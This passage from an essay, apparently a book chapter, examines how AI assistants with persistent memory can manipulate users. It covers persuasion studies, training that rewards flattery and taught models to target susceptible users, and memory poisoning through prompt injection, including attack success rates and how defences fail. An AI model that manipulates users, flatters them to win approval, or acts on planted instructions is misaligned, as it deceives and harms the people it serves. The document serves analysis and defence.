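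Open guilt trips are a problem for the account. Suppose Nadia tells her mother that she may move to another city, and her mother answers, "After everything I've done for you?" Nadia sees what her mother is doing and understands how it works, but gives in anyway. Most people would call this manipulation, though nothing about it is hidden. The philosopher Michael Klenk uses cases of open manipulation to argue that manipulators are careless rather than secretive. In his view, they choose a form of influence because it works, without caring whether it helps the other person see what reasons they have.

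Klenk's account may be too broad, since an advertiser who picks a catchy tune seems to fit it. But it suits assistants better, because a company can train software to bring up whichever memory most often leads to a sale, even if the software has no intentions. Secrecy matters separately, because people can't resist influence they don't notice.

### Hostile scaffolding and the gambling machine

Much of an assistant's influence comes from its user's reliance on it to think a task through. In *Hostile Scaffolding*, Timms and Spurrett call scaffolding hostile when it harms the person attempting a task and benefits someone else who helped place or shape it. A planner that wastes its owner's time isn't hostile just because a competitor benefits, but it would be if the competitor had recommended it for that purpose.

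Whether scaffolding is hostile depends on the task. Nadia's memory store might help her compare commutes and still work against her when she decides how much rent to pay.

Timms and Spurrett's main example is the electronic gambling machine, where the player's task is deciding whether to stop playing. Players of early mechanical slot machines could watch the reels and learn roughly how often each symbol came up. On a modern machine, a random number generator determines the result and the reels only display it. Virtual reel mapping lets the generator draw from many more positions than the player can see, most of them losing.

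Suppose each of a slot machine's three reels shows 22 positions, one of them the jackpot symbol. A player would reasonably put the chance of a jackpot at 1 in 22³, or about 1 in 10,600. If the machine's generator really draws from 64 positions per reel, with one jackpot among them, the chance is 1 in 64³, or about 1 in 262,000. The extra losing positions tend to sit on either side of the jackpot symbol, so players see many near misses, which seem to keep them playing.

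Casinos' tracking systems are closer to an assistant's memory because they record every bet, the speed of play and the timing of breaks over a player's whole history. In 2005 Harrah's, a casino company, planned a system that estimated how much each player could lose before giving up and sent a member of staff with vouchers just before that "pain point". The most valuable players disliked the interruption, so casinos turned to less obtrusive methods, such as credits that appear directly on the machine. Nadia's rent limit is also a pain point, and her assistant doesn't need to estimate it because she supplied it herself.

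Kim Sterelny, the philosopher who doubts that tools merge with minds, also doubts that this kind of exploitation usually benefits the exploiter. Someone who forged an underground map couldn't know who would read it or when, and passengers could check it against many other copies. He sees serious danger mainly in one-to-one dealings with high stakes, such as someone altering Otto's notebook. Timms and Spurrett reply that a casino controls the whole environment and tracks each player, and that phones give companies similar control without a building. An assistant's store has even less of the protection Sterelny describes, because there is only one copy and one reader, and the provider knows when the user consults it.

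Spurrett predicts in *The Extended Cuckoo* that a form of manipulation will probably occur if its producer gains more from it than they lose and can find it with their methods of experiment. This applies more to some uses of a user's stored memory than to others. Falsifying a customer's rent limit for a €200 referral fee would risk a scandal, whereas wording a recommendation to suit her costs almost nothing and leaves little trace.

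### Three ways to steer through memory

*Tailoring* is using stored facts to shape an appeal, as when the assistant stresses a flat's dry walls because it knows about Nadia's asthma. *Selection* is choosing which memories to bring up. If she asks whether to stay in her job, the assistant could mention her complaints about her manager but leave out the month when she enjoyed her work. *Alteration* is changing the record, for example by raising her €1,100 limit to €1,400.

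Tailoring happens when the model writes its reply, selection happens in the retrieval procedure r, and alteration happens in the memory M. Only alteration would leave anything false in the memory for Nadia to find. An outsider who plants content in the memory also alters it, but this section considers only the routes open to the provider or the assistant.

### What personal data adds to persuasion

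*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, provides the best estimate of how much tailoring adds to persuasion. Nearly 77,000 UK adults talked with one of 19 language models, which tried to persuade them of a position on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. Some models received personal data, such as the participant's explanation of their view and, in some versions, their age, gender and party.

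Without personal data, a conversation moved people by 8.5 points. Personal data added 0.43 points on average (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64), and no method of using it added more than 1 point. An instruction to supply facts and evidence increased the effect much more, from 8.3 to 10.6 points. Personal data helps only if different people respond to different arguments, and these results suggest that most people respond to similar ones.

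Other findings are mixed. PsyPost's *Artificial intelligence reveals flaws in major theories of political persuasion* (2026) reports trials in which personalised messages did no better than one generic message. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (2026) reports that accurately personalised charity appeals raised donations in only one of two studies. Messages personalised to the wrong kind of person did worse than generic ones, so an outdated memory store could weaken an appeal. However, ChatGPT messages matched to people's psychological profiles have influenced how much they would pay or donate.

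None of these trials came close to fourteen months of conversation. The nearest direct test is *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at Google DeepMind, which develops Gemini. In it, 992 people talked to a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. The chatbot had either no personal information, summaries of the earlier sessions, or a profile from a long questionnaire.

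Everyone felt closer to the chatbot as the days passed, and memory made no difference to this. In a final test that asked for new uses of a household object, people with the memory chatbot accepted no more impossible suggestions than the others did, but they accepted slightly more plausible ones. The number of personal details they disclosed also grew faster from day to day. The results for plausible suggestions and disclosure came from exploratory analyses that did not correct for the many comparisons, so they may be due to chance. If the disclosure result is real, a chatbot's memory leads people to tell it more, which gives it more to remember.

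The chatbot wasn't trying to steer anyone, so the trial shows how memory affects trust and reliance, but not how well a company could exploit that memory. Political trials also don't test the use of the most valuable information in Nadia's store, such as her rent limit, which an agency could exploit without making any argument.

A system built to persuade would also remember different things. *MERIT* (2026) describes a persuasion agent that deals with the same person over several years and records how trusting and receptive they seem, which strategies have worked on them and what concessions they have made. Knowing which tactic worked last time may be more useful than knowing someone's age and party, but the estimate of 0.43 points doesn't include the effect of that knowledge.

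### One open argument and eight weeks of hints

Current models don't need personal data to be very persuasive. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared models with ordinary people, professional canvassers and elite debaters, including four world champions. The experts had cash incentives, and the debaters also had time for paid research. The models were more persuasive than every group. They lost their advantage only when the researchers made them write as slowly and briefly as the debaters, which cut the checkable claims in a conversation from about 37 to 12. Participants were poor at telling true claims from false ones.

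Everyone in that contest had agreed to a conversation about a set topic. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, came closer to testing the gradual, hidden influence that people fear. They gave 3,160 people a chatbot to use for eight weeks. One group's chatbot secretly argued against each person's view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. A second group had an ordinary chatbot, and a third had an ordinary chatbot followed by one openly persuasive conversation.

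*AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Herweg, 2026) reports an experiment in which participants chose between two virtual index funds, one clearly better than the other, and a chatbot promoted one of them.

| What the AI did | What the researchers measured | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Argued a political case in one conversation (Hackenburg and colleagues) | Agreement, from 0 to 100 | 12.9 points at once; 1.9 after 5 to 10 months |
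| Asked for a donation (Hackenburg and colleagues) | Share of a £1 bonus given to charity | 21.3 percentage points, against 6.6 for canvassers |
| Argued covertly for eight weeks (Velez and colleagues) | Position on a policy, as a two-way choice | 1 percentage point |
| Argued openly once (Velez and colleagues) | The same | 21 percentage points |
| Promoted the worse fund (Herweg) | Share choosing the better fund | Down almost 30 percentage points |

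The gap between 1 and 21 points partly reflects exposure. The covert chatbot could influence people only when its topic came up, and most people don't often discuss economic policy with a chatbot. The open conversation also came at the end, so its effect had less time to fade. If it faded as much as the effect Hackenburg and colleagues followed up, about 3 of the 21 points would remain some months later. Covert influence would still look weak, but the gap would be smaller.

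Nadia raises the subject of flats with her assistant herself, so Herweg's result is the more worrying one for her. The chatbot's influence didn't depend on memory, and it was just as strong when participants learned that the chatbot came from a bank with an interest in the sale.

Disclosure worked better in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), which tested it on 60 political issues and found that telling people about a chatbot's persuasive intent made it less persuasive. The results may differ because people who are told "this assistant will try to change your mind" know what to watch for, while people who are told "this bank earns money from the fund" still have to work out how that affects the advice.

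### Choosing which memories to bring up

No published experiment seems to have tested whether an assistant can steer people by choosing which of their own memories to mention. The closest is Yang's experiment with the cancellation letter. When the assistant questioned the decision, the share of people who sent a letter was 8 points lower if the assistant cited their own earlier reasons than if it didn't. This is what one would expect if people find their own words hard to dismiss, but with only about 60 people in each group, the difference could easily be chance.

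In 1994 Michael Anderson, Robert Bjork and Elizabeth Bjork had people study lists of words by category, such as kinds of fruit, and then practise recalling some of them. The practice made the other words in the same category harder to recall later. If the assistant keeps reminding Nadia of her quarrels at work, she might think about them more and also find the good days harder to remember. Recalling word lists is very different from remembering events at work, though, and nobody has shown the effect with an assistant's reminders.

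Selection is harder to detect than a lie because every memory the assistant mentions can be accurate. It is also hard to avoid, since r must leave out most of the store. A fair selection would give Nadia the memories that bear on her question, including those that weigh against the assistant's answer. To check this, a provider could ask the model the same question with different sets of her memories and see whether the omissions consistently favour one answer, such as renewing her subscription.

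### Changing the record

People are bad at noticing changes to records they rely on. In 2019 Evan Risko and colleagues had participants save word lists in a file they expected to use later, then secretly added a word to one list. Participants rarely noticed, and they tended to accept the added word as one they had saved. *Memory Manipulations in Extended Reality* (2023) describes a similar risk with altered pictures, which can make people confidently remember events that never happened.

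Conversation with a chatbot can create false memories even if the chatbot keeps no record. In 2024, Samantha Chan and colleagues showed 200 people a video of a robbery and then asked some of them misleading questions. One group answered the questions in a conversation with a language-model chatbot, which confirmed and elaborated on their wrong answers. This group formed more than three times as many false memories as people who were not questioned, and 1.7 times as many as people who answered the same questions in a written survey. The chatbot group still had as many false memories a week later.

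Neither experiment involved an assistant's store, and there seems to be no direct test of whether users notice changes to one. Nadia cares more about her rent than a participant cares about a word on a list, so she might be more alert. But she might also be less likely to notice a change, because months may pass between her stating the limit and seeing it again, and she may never look at the entry itself. In the experiment with the substituted letter, most people sent wording they hadn't asked for even though it was on the screen.

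A false entry may be most dangerous in a record that is nearly always right. Spurrett imagines a community that lives by plundering shipwrecks and supplies sailors with charts that are accurate everywhere except near its own rocks. Every safe voyage gives the sailors another reason to trust the chart. Similarly, if the store is right about Nadia's asthma, her commute and her sister's birthday, she has little reason to question the figure for her rent.

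### How training on approval can change what people want

So far, someone has had to decide to steer the user. Training could produce the same result without such a decision. Micah Carroll and colleagues set out the reasoning in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024). Most methods of training treat a person's preferences as fixed, but conversations with an assistant can change them. Let θ_t stand for what the user values at time t, a_t for the assistant's reply, and R for the user's approval of it. In simplified form, training that aims for the most approval over T conversations maximises:

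R(a_1, θ_1) + R(a_2, θ_2) + … + R(a_T, θ_T)

The assistant can raise this sum with replies that suit the user's values or with replies that change those values into ones that are easier to satisfy.

Suppose Nadia at first rates frank advice 7 out of 10 and praise 6. Over 30 conversations, frank advice would earn the assistant 210 points. If the assistant praises her instead, and after ten conversations she likes praise enough to rate it 9, it earns 10 × 6 + 20 × 9 = 240. Training that maximises total points would favour praise, even though Nadia preferred frank advice at the start.

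Judging every reply by her original values would remove the incentive, since praise would then score only 180. But it would also penalize an assistant for helping her discover an interest she was later glad to have. Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways of defining the goal and found that each risked either allowing unwelcome influence or making the system too cautious to be useful.

The incentive is weaker if training scores one reply or one conversation at a time, because the assistant then gains nothing from a change whose benefits appear a month later. It grows when a company trains the assistant on long-term measures, such as whether users keep their subscriptions.

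Later in 2024, Marcus Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained language models on feedback from simulated users and found that the models learned to manipulate them. When only 2% of the users were susceptible, the models learned to target those users and behave normally with the rest, so an average across all users would hardly show the manipulation. Persistent memory would give a real system much more information for identifying susceptible people.

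A milder case reached real users in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, because the update had made the model excessively flattering. The company attributed this partly to a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It said memory sometimes made the flattery worse, though it had no evidence that this happened broadly. The episode shows that training on approval can produce flattery, but not that the flattery changed what users wanted.

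Users' approval is also a poor guide to whether an assistant is manipulating them. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026) cites research in which users consistently trusted and preferred flattering chatbots. In Costello, Pelrine and colleagues' *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (2026), models argued for or against a conspiracy theory that participants were unsure about. People whose chatbot promoted the theory rated the chatbot as more informative, and trusted AI more afterward, than people whose chatbot debunked it. A later correction undid the increase in belief that the promoting chatbots had caused. Instructing the models to use only accurate information also made them much worse at promoting conspiracies. That instruction would do less to prevent manipulation through the selection of what to mention, which can work with accurate information alone.

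### Which fears the evidence supports

The evidence weakens the fear that a detailed profile gives an AI special power to change a person's opinions, or that a chatbot could quietly reverse someone's politics over a couple of months. In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that the strong effects found in studies have not appeared in the real world, although campaigns and intelligence agencies have good reason to use them. Covert influence is hard to observe, so its apparent absence doesn't prove that it isn't happening, but that absence is consistent with the small effect that Velez and colleagues measured.

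A small average effect can still matter to society. If an assistant with 100 million users moved their opinion on a policy by 1 percentage point, that would amount to a million people changing sides. The risk to Nadia's own judgment would still be small, unless a few people are much easier to influence than average and she is one of them.

The evidence is much stronger that an assistant can steer a choice its user has asked for help with. Herweg's participants picked a worse fund, and the models in the sponsored-flight experiment would recommend a worse deal. Neither effect requires memory, but memory makes requests for help with choices more common, because people can hand over more of their decisions to an assistant that already knows their circumstances.

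Alteration is the least tested of the three routes. The experiments on lists and false memories suggest it would work on many people, but there is no evidence that a provider has tried it. Slow changes in what users want are also largely unmeasured outside simulations, because studies lasting five days or eight weeks are short compared with the years people may spend with one assistant.

### The EU's ban on manipulative techniques

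The European Union's AI Act has banned some manipulative uses of AI since February 2025, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Article 5 covers systems that use subliminal or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques". The ban applies only if the system aims to materially distort people's behaviour, or has that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The system must also lead them to take a decision they would not otherwise have taken, in a way that causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. A separate rule covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or social or economic situation.

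If a provider secretly raised Nadia's limit to €1,400 and she signed a lease she couldn't afford, the ban would probably apply, because the technique would be deceptive, the decision easy to identify and the harm serious. The case for applying it to the agency's flat at €1,090 is weaker. She would lose €1,680 a year, but the rent would be within the limit she had set herself, and the Act's preamble accepts ordinary advertising that complies with the law.

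Slow influence fits the wording even less well. Suppose the system raised her recorded limit by €10 a month, each time because she had looked at a slightly more expensive flat. After a year the limit would be €1,220, and no single change would have appreciably impaired her judgment. If months of conversation had changed what she wanted, she might defend the decision as her own. To show that she would otherwise have decided differently, a regulator would need to know what she would have wanted without the assistant.

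The Act could still apply here, because it covers effects as well as aims, and under its preamble a provider need not have intended the harm. The preamble's discussion of exploiting people's vulnerabilities also includes harm that accumulates over time. But because the Act uses the word "purposefully", a provider could argue that flattery was an accident of training. A regulator would have the best chance of proving slow influence across many users, by comparing people whose assistants had the feature in question with similar people whose assistants did not. Providers often run such comparisons when they test a new version, so they may already have the best evidence.

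## Memory poisoning by outsiders

A provider can change Nadia's store because it runs the software, but an outsider has to get the assistant to make the change. Suppose Nadia asks her assistant to summarise an article on a letting agency's website, and the page contains text meant for the assistant. The assistant summarises the article accurately, but it also records in her store that she prefers to rent through this agency. When she asks for flats weeks later, the assistant lists the agency's first.

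This is *memory poisoning*, in which an outsider gets false or self-serving content into the store so that it shapes later sessions. The outsider needs no password and never sees the store, because the assistant writes the entry itself, using the same update procedure that saved Nadia's asthma diagnosis.

### Prompt injection and corrupted training data

In a *prompt injection*, someone hides instructions in content that an assistant reads, such as an email or a web page, and the assistant follows them. Yang and colleagues give the example of an email that gets an agent to forward an invoice to a stranger. An agent without memory might leak only that invoice, but one that saves the instruction as its user's preference might forward every later invoice too, long after the email is no longer in the text it receives.

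Memory poisoning often begins with a prompt injection, but it can also happen without one. A page that contains no instructions could state something false, and the assistant might save the claim because it looks worth remembering.

Corrupting a model's training changes its parameters, which every user shares. *AlignPoison* (2026) describes an attack on a model that recommends products. Before the attack, a metal clamp was not among the model's top 50 suggestions for a test shopper. Afterwards, it came first for the same request. Nadia couldn't repair such a model by deleting anything from her account. Memory poisoning doesn't change the parameters. It affects only the people or agents who use the poisoned memory store, and deleting the right text can undo it if someone can find that text.

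*The Like Trap* (2026) points out that most poisoning studies assume the planted content has already reached its victim. The rates they report therefore don't account for the chance that Nadia never opens the agency's page.

### Written, retrieved, acted on

Once the assistant has read the page, the planted content must still pass three stages. The update procedure U has to write it to memory, the retrieval procedure r has to return it in a later session, and the model has to act on it. Suppose the assistant writes 60% of planted entries, retrieves half of those it has written, and acts on 70% of those it retrieves. The chance that a planted entry affects a given later session is then:

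0.6 × 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.21

Halving any one of these rates halves the result, to 0.105. So for a single later session, a designer can work on whichever stage is easiest to improve.

Over many sessions the stages stop being equal, because the assistant writes the entry once but can retrieve it again and again. Suppose Nadia asks about flats in ten later sessions and, for simplicity, each session is independent. Once the entry is in the store, each session has a 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35 chance of going wrong. The chance that at least one does, including the 0.6 chance that the assistant wrote the entry at all, is:

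0.6 × (1 − 0.65^10) ≈ 0.59

Halving the writing rate cuts this to about 0.30, but halving the retrieval rate cuts it only to about 0.51. The true difference would be smaller, because real sessions aren't independent. A search that misses the entry once will probably miss it again for similar questions. Still, keeping a bad entry out matters more the longer someone uses the assistant.

Measuring only an attack's overall success rate doesn't show which stage failed, and it can leave too few cases to study the later stages. In *Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 saved only 15 planted entries to memory in the tests that aimed to change an agent's actions. That was too few to show what the model would do with such an entry, so the researchers tested the later stages separately. GPT-5.5 saved up to 99.8% of planted entries. Once a model had retrieved one,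 it took the action the attacker wanted in 60–89% of cases, depending on the model. The researchers had used an automated search to make the planted text more effective, so a casual attempt would probably do worse.

### Why eager agents are easier to poison

The most systematic study of how planted entries get into memory is by Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*. They are a different team from the one that studied ChatGPT users' donated data. They identify four channels through which agents write to long-term memory:

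- Something the agent reads tells it to save a piece of information, and it does.
- The agent has standing instructions to save whatever seems useful, and it judges that a text qualifies.
- A conversation ends or grows too long, and the agent condenses it into a summary that it keeps.
- The agent turns a finished task into a procedure that it can reuse.

They also list nine weaknesses that let attackers exploit these channels. Two are in the model, which receives all text as one stream and can't reliably separate instructions from information or identify who wrote what. Two are in the agent's instructions, which are vague about what to save and don't require it to treat outside text differently when it summarises.

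The other five are in the surrounding software. For example, after the decision to save an entry, the software typically stores it without checking it. An agent that refines its own procedures can also entrench a bad step, because it treats a run that finished without errors as evidence that the procedure works.

Dash and colleagues then sorted attacks into six classes and built MPBench, a set of 3,240 test cases. In each case, an agent carried out an ordinary task, such as handling email or files, that exposed it to planted content. The researchers checked whether the content had entered the agent's memory, then opened a new session with a related request to see whether the content influenced the agent. They tested two personal agents, OpenClaw and Hermes. The "later effect" columns below count only cases in which the agent had written the planted content to memory.

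| Class of attack | OpenClaw: written | OpenClaw: later effect | Hermes: written | Hermes: later effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct command to save something | 18.3% | 44.2% | 42.7% | 86.3% |
| Command that relies on the user's routine "yes" | 67.9% | 13.8% | 76.0% | 92.8% |
| Content that survives summarising because it seems important | 45.1% | 11.3% | 85.2% | 69.9% |
| False information that looks worth saving | 8.3% | 5.9% | 64.5% | 42.1% |
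| False record of a past success | 31.7% | 11.7% | 73.3% | 35.5% |
| Bad step in a reusable procedure | Not applicable | Not applicable | 58.3% | 61.7% |
| Average | 34.3% | 17.4% | 66.7% | 64.7% |

Hermes wrote planted content about twice as often as OpenClaw, but their overall effects differed much more. Multiplying the two rates within each class and averaging the results gives about 5% for OpenClaw and 43% for Hermes.

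Dash and colleagues attribute this to the agents' design. Hermes saves memories more freely and loads them into the model's instructions at the start of every session, while OpenClaw searches its memory only when it decides to. They conclude that agents built to write and retrieve memories more readily, which helps them with long tasks, are correspondingly easier to poison.

Results from two agents on one model, GPT-OSS-120B, can't prove a general rule, since Hermes and OpenClaw may differ in other ways that matter. But the stage calculation supports the conclusion. An agent that always loads its whole memory has a retrieval rate of 1, which would raise the overall rate in the invented example from 0.21 to 0.42. Many consumer assistants have reportedly loaded memory this way.

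### One planted entry, many later tasks

MPBench checks the effect of a planted entry in one follow-up session. Yang and colleagues built MemoryDojo to follow an entry for much longer. It has 155 series of tasks in office work, travel, banking and Slack, some as long as 60 sessions. In the main tests, the planted text appears once, in something the agent reads during its first task, and the attacker does nothing more.

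The researchers tested five memory systems with the model GPT-5.6 Luna. The results below are for series that stayed within one kind of work and used text that another model had refined against each system.

| Memory system | Planted text written | Retrieved in later tasks | Acted on when retrieved | Later tasks affected | Series with any later task affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 98% | 93% | 47% | 44% | 71% |
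| Graphiti | 100% | 31% | 30% | 9% | 30% |
| Letta | 96% | 72% | 64% | 46% | 51% |
| Mem0 | 77% | 72% | 29% | 21% | 40% |
| Memora | 99% | 93% | 32% | 30% | 67% |

The retrieval rate covers all later tasks, including those in series where the system never wrote the planted text. It already accounts for the writing rate, so multiplying it by the next column gives the share of later tasks affected.

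Graphiti stored the planted text every time but seldom retrieved it, so it was the least affected of the five. A test that counted only writes would have ranked it worst. In one banking series that the researchers inspected, which used unrefined text, Graphiti had stored the text word for word, but its search returned only short facts about how things were related, which didn't include the text.

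With every system, the refined text affected a larger share of later tasks than of the tasks in which the agent first read it (44% versus 19% for A-MEM). Someone watching the agent closely when it first read the text would often have seen nothing wrong.

A long history gives some protection, because the assistant may retrieve genuine memories instead of the planted one. Yang and colleagues also ran series of mixed tasks that began with about 50 earlier conversations in memory. Planted text affected none of the later tasks with Letta and 5.3% with Memora, the worst of the five. Even so, 45% of Memora's series had at least one affected task. Nadia's fourteen months of memories would make a bad answer less likely on any given day, but she uses the assistant almost every day, so she could still get one eventually.

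Planted content also spreads. When an agent retrieves it and acts on it, U can copy it from the record of that session into a new entry. With A-MEM, 63% of the later tasks that retrieved planted content retrieved at least one such copy, so deleting the original entry would often not have stopped the content from being retrieved.

### Attack or advertisement

Companies have already tried to plant entries in the memory of real assistants. Microsoft (2026) reported in February that some websites had "Summarize with AI" buttons that opened the visitor's own assistant with a request already filled in. The request was for a summary, but it also included an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source, or something similar. Over 60 days of checking links in emails, Microsoft found 50 such requests from 31 companies in more than a dozen industries, including health and finance. All were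 legitimate businesses, and one sold security products.

Microsoft counted attempts, so its finding shows that ordinary companies are willing to attempt memory poisoning, but not how often recommendations changed or how many users received worse advice. Microsoft says the effect varied between assistants and over time, and that it could no longer reproduce some behaviours reported earlier in its own assistant, Copilot.

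Microsoft traced the practice to ready-made tools, including one called CiteMET, the name of a method that the marketer Metehan Yesilyurt had promoted the year before. Yesilyurt (2025), in *Why "AI Share Buttons" Might Be the Smartest Growth Hack*, calls the method "SEO for AI memory", after search engine optimisation, which means making a page rank higher in search results. On this view, the button is like a social media share button, and since every website that search engines index already feeds AI systems, a company with good content may as well guide how those systems cite it. A defender could add that visitors choose to click the button, and that advertisers have always called themselves trusted.

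The button differs from search engine optimisation because it tries to write in a private record, where the company's boast can pass for the user's own preference. A search ranking is public, so competitors can respond to it, and users see the other results. A visitor who clicks for a summary has agreed only to a summary. Microsoft compares the practice to adware, software that gets onto people's devices without their informed consent and keeps showing them advertisements.

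The buttons are advertising because they are meant to sell something, and they are also an attack because they change someone's records without permission, however respectable the company is. Similarly, a plumber who sneaks into a stranger's kitchen and writes a phone number in the address book is both advertising and trespassing, even if the plumber does excellent work.

An honest label for the button would be "Summarise this page and tell my assistant to prefer us". Anyone who clicked it would have chosen both, and the memory entry would be as legitimate as any other preference. Probably few people would click it, which suggests that the method depends on not telling users about the instruction to their assistant.

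The harm can also go beyond what the company intended. Many of the websites had comment sections or forums, and Microsoft warns that an assistant told to trust a whole site may also trust whatever strangers post there.

### Defences that read the text

One defence is to scan text for hidden instructions before the assistant saves it. Dash and colleagues tried four filters designed for prompt injection. The best one caught 68% of the poisoning attempts while wrongly flagging 1% of harmless texts. It caught 84% of attempts that contained recognisable commands or similar signs, but only 43% of those that looked like ordinary information. Adapting this filter to memory poisoning did not help.

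*Utility Under Attack* (Karunanidhi, 2026) shows how badly filters can fail against plain falsehoods. The test used 120 questions about a user's past conversations. For each question, Karunanidhi added to the memory three short exchanges that stated a wrong answer in everyday language. These 360 entries made up about 1.2% of the memory, but they cut the share of correct answers from 85% to 30%. A filter that caught 83% of hidden instructions in a separate test rejected none of the 360 entries.

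A better filter of this kind would hardly help, because a false sentence can look exactly like a true one. If an entry lists the most Nadia can pay as €1,400 a month when the real figure is €1,100, the filter could catch the error only if it already had the correct figure.

Judging an entry's source and possible effects as well as its wording works better. In *When Agents Remember Too Much*, Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026) attacked five memory agents through emails and calendar invitations. The agents saved about 98% of the planted content, and the average activation rate was about 60%. They then added a strict policy on what to save, in which a language model scored each candidate entry for its source, potential for harm and other features. They also added a second check at retrieval. With both defenses, average attack success fell below 12% with three of the four models and to 20% with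 the small model Llama 3.1 8B.

The agents remained almost as useful, though Llama also rejected many legitimate memories. The attackers in this test did not know about the defence, so an attack designed to evade it would probably work better.

### Recording where each entry came from

A system can note an entry's source without knowing whether the entry is true. Nadia's own words can get one label and text from a web page another. Karunanidhi tested a memory product, built by Karunanidhi's own company, that uses such labels when it ranks entries for retrieval. In simplified form, each entry's score is:

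score = w_s × similarity + w_t × trust

Similarity measures how closely the entry matches the question, and w_s and w_t are the weights given to similarity and trust. The trust value is 0.7 for the user's own conversations and 0 for untrusted sources. A planted entry therefore outranks a genuine one only if its similarity is higher by more than 0.7 × w_t / w_s.

With the product's original weights of 0.15 for trust and 0.60 for similarity, a planted entry needed a similarity lead of 0.175 to outrank a more trusted one. The planted entries had a lead of 0.32 because their wording resembled the questions, so the defence made no measurable difference. Raising the trust weight to 0.35 and lowering the similarity weight to 0.45 increased the required lead to 0.544, and correct answers rose from 30% to 47.5%.

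The stronger setting can block true information, which is a serious drawback. In another test, Karunanidhi planted no entries, but labelled those containing the true answers as untrusted. Correct answers fell from 86% to 4% because the system never retrieved those entries. In Nadia's case, an assistant with this setting might never recall a viewing time that a landlord had sent by email.

The test was an extreme case, since few users get all their important information from outsiders. Karunanidhi suggests limiting how much of the retrieved text can come from untrusted sources, instead of lowering the score of untrusted text, but has not built this. The result is more believable than most results from companies testing their own products because it is so unflattering.

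Labels fail if an attacker can change them. *Forget to Improve* (2026) reports that scoring memory entries by source cut the attack success rate from about 80% to zero, but that some attacks succeeded again when attackers forged the source.

Even without forgery, a label can get lost when the assistant rewrites what it has read. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (Louck, 2026) describes an agent that saves a note about a web page in its own words, so the note later looks like the agent's own harmless memory. The source can also disappear when a trusted tool repeats an outsider's text, or when several planted entries seem to confirm one another.

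### Separating trusted from untrusted content

Louck's remedy is to label content when it arrives and make everything derived from it inherit the label. Untrusted content can still appear in answers, along with its source, but it cannot by itself justify making a payment, changing settings or sending data. Before any of these actions, two independent trusted sources must confirm the relevant detail, or the user must approve the specific action.

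If an email gave a new bank account for Nadia's deposit, the assistant would have to show her the payee and the amount before paying, even if it had read the email months earlier and had since summarised it.

In tests on eight models, agents without a defence carried out the attacker's action in 84% of direct attacks and 68% of attacks that disguised the source. With Louck's method, agents never carried out the attacker's action, and they still carried out every legitimate action that trusted sources had confirmed. Legitimate actions without such confirmation needed the user's approval, which is a reasonable requirement for a payment. This protection depends on the system labelling sources correctly, so an attacker who took over trusted sources could still succeed.

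The method also does not stop a planted entry from biasing an answer, as Louck acknowledges. It would protect Nadia's deposit but not her choice of flat. The companies in Microsoft's report wanted only favourable mentions, so most of their entries would still be effective. Showing the source beside the recommendation would help if Nadia read it.

### Asking, reviewing and rolling back

An assistant could also ask the user before it saves anything to memory. The 65 people in the study of donated ChatGPT data had about 32 entries each, so asking about every entry would have meant only about 32 questions per person over at least three months. The burden would be much greater with systems that keep rewriting memory in the background.

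Asking the user before saving an entry stops those the user would recognise as wrong or unwanted, but it misses plausible ones and fails when people agree out of habit. One attack class in MPBench exploits this habit, and it got planted content into OpenClaw's memory more often than any other class. A question such as "Save this? It comes from a letting agency's website" would be harder to approve without thinking than "Save this?", and the assistant could ask it only about content from outside.

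For entries already in the store, Microsoft advises users to review their memories and delete any that they don't remember creating. But assistants write many entries unasked, so it is normal for Nadia to find some she doesn't remember creating. Microsoft also suggests clearing memory from time to time, especially after clicking a questionable link. Clearing memory removes planted entries the user can't identify, but it would also remove Nadia's rent limit and standing instructions.

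*Rollback* means returning the store to an earlier state. If the assistant wrote the planted entry in session 150 and Nadia discovers it after session 200, the provider could restore M_149, the memory as it was before the entry. This removes the entry and every copy of it made since, but also everything genuine the assistant learned in those 51 sessions.

A record of which entries led to which others would allow a more precise repair. *MemLineage* (Ouyang, 2026) proposes a system that signs each entry with its source and tracks which retrieved entries influenced each new one. The provider could then delete the planted entry and the entries it influenced, and keep the rest. This works only if the system judges influence correctly. In Louck's tests, a defence modelled on this approach still let through 47% of attacks that disguised the source. Deleting entries also can't undo what Nadia has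 already done, such as signing a lease.

### Otto's handwriting

Memory poisoning can succeed because nobody questions the planted entry. The model treats what r returns as background knowledge about Nadia, and Nadia trusts the answer. Otto trusts his notebook just as automatically, and that trust is one of the conditions for the notebook to be part of his mind. So the trust that can make a store part of someone's mind also makes it vulnerable to poisoning.

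Otto can recognise his own handwriting, so if a stranger added a line to his notebook, he might notice it without having to doubt the rest. Nadia lacks this defence because the limit she dictated and the preference the agency planted appear in the same typeface in her store. Reliable labels for each entry's source would serve a similar purpose to handwriting, letting her keep trusting her own words automatically and question only the entries that came from others.

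## The case for treating providers as fiduciaries

Source labels would help protect Nadia from a letting agency's website, but they would do little to protect her from the provider, which writes the labels, runs the search and trains the model. She can't inspect any of this, and she has already given the provider her rent limit, her diagnosis and her plans. People are in a similar position with a lawyer or a trustee. The law protects them by making the lawyer or trustee a *fiduciary*, someone legally bound to act in another person's interest because they hold discretionary power over that person's affairs. Several scholars want the same obligation to apply to companies that provide AI assistants.

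### What makes a relationship fiduciary

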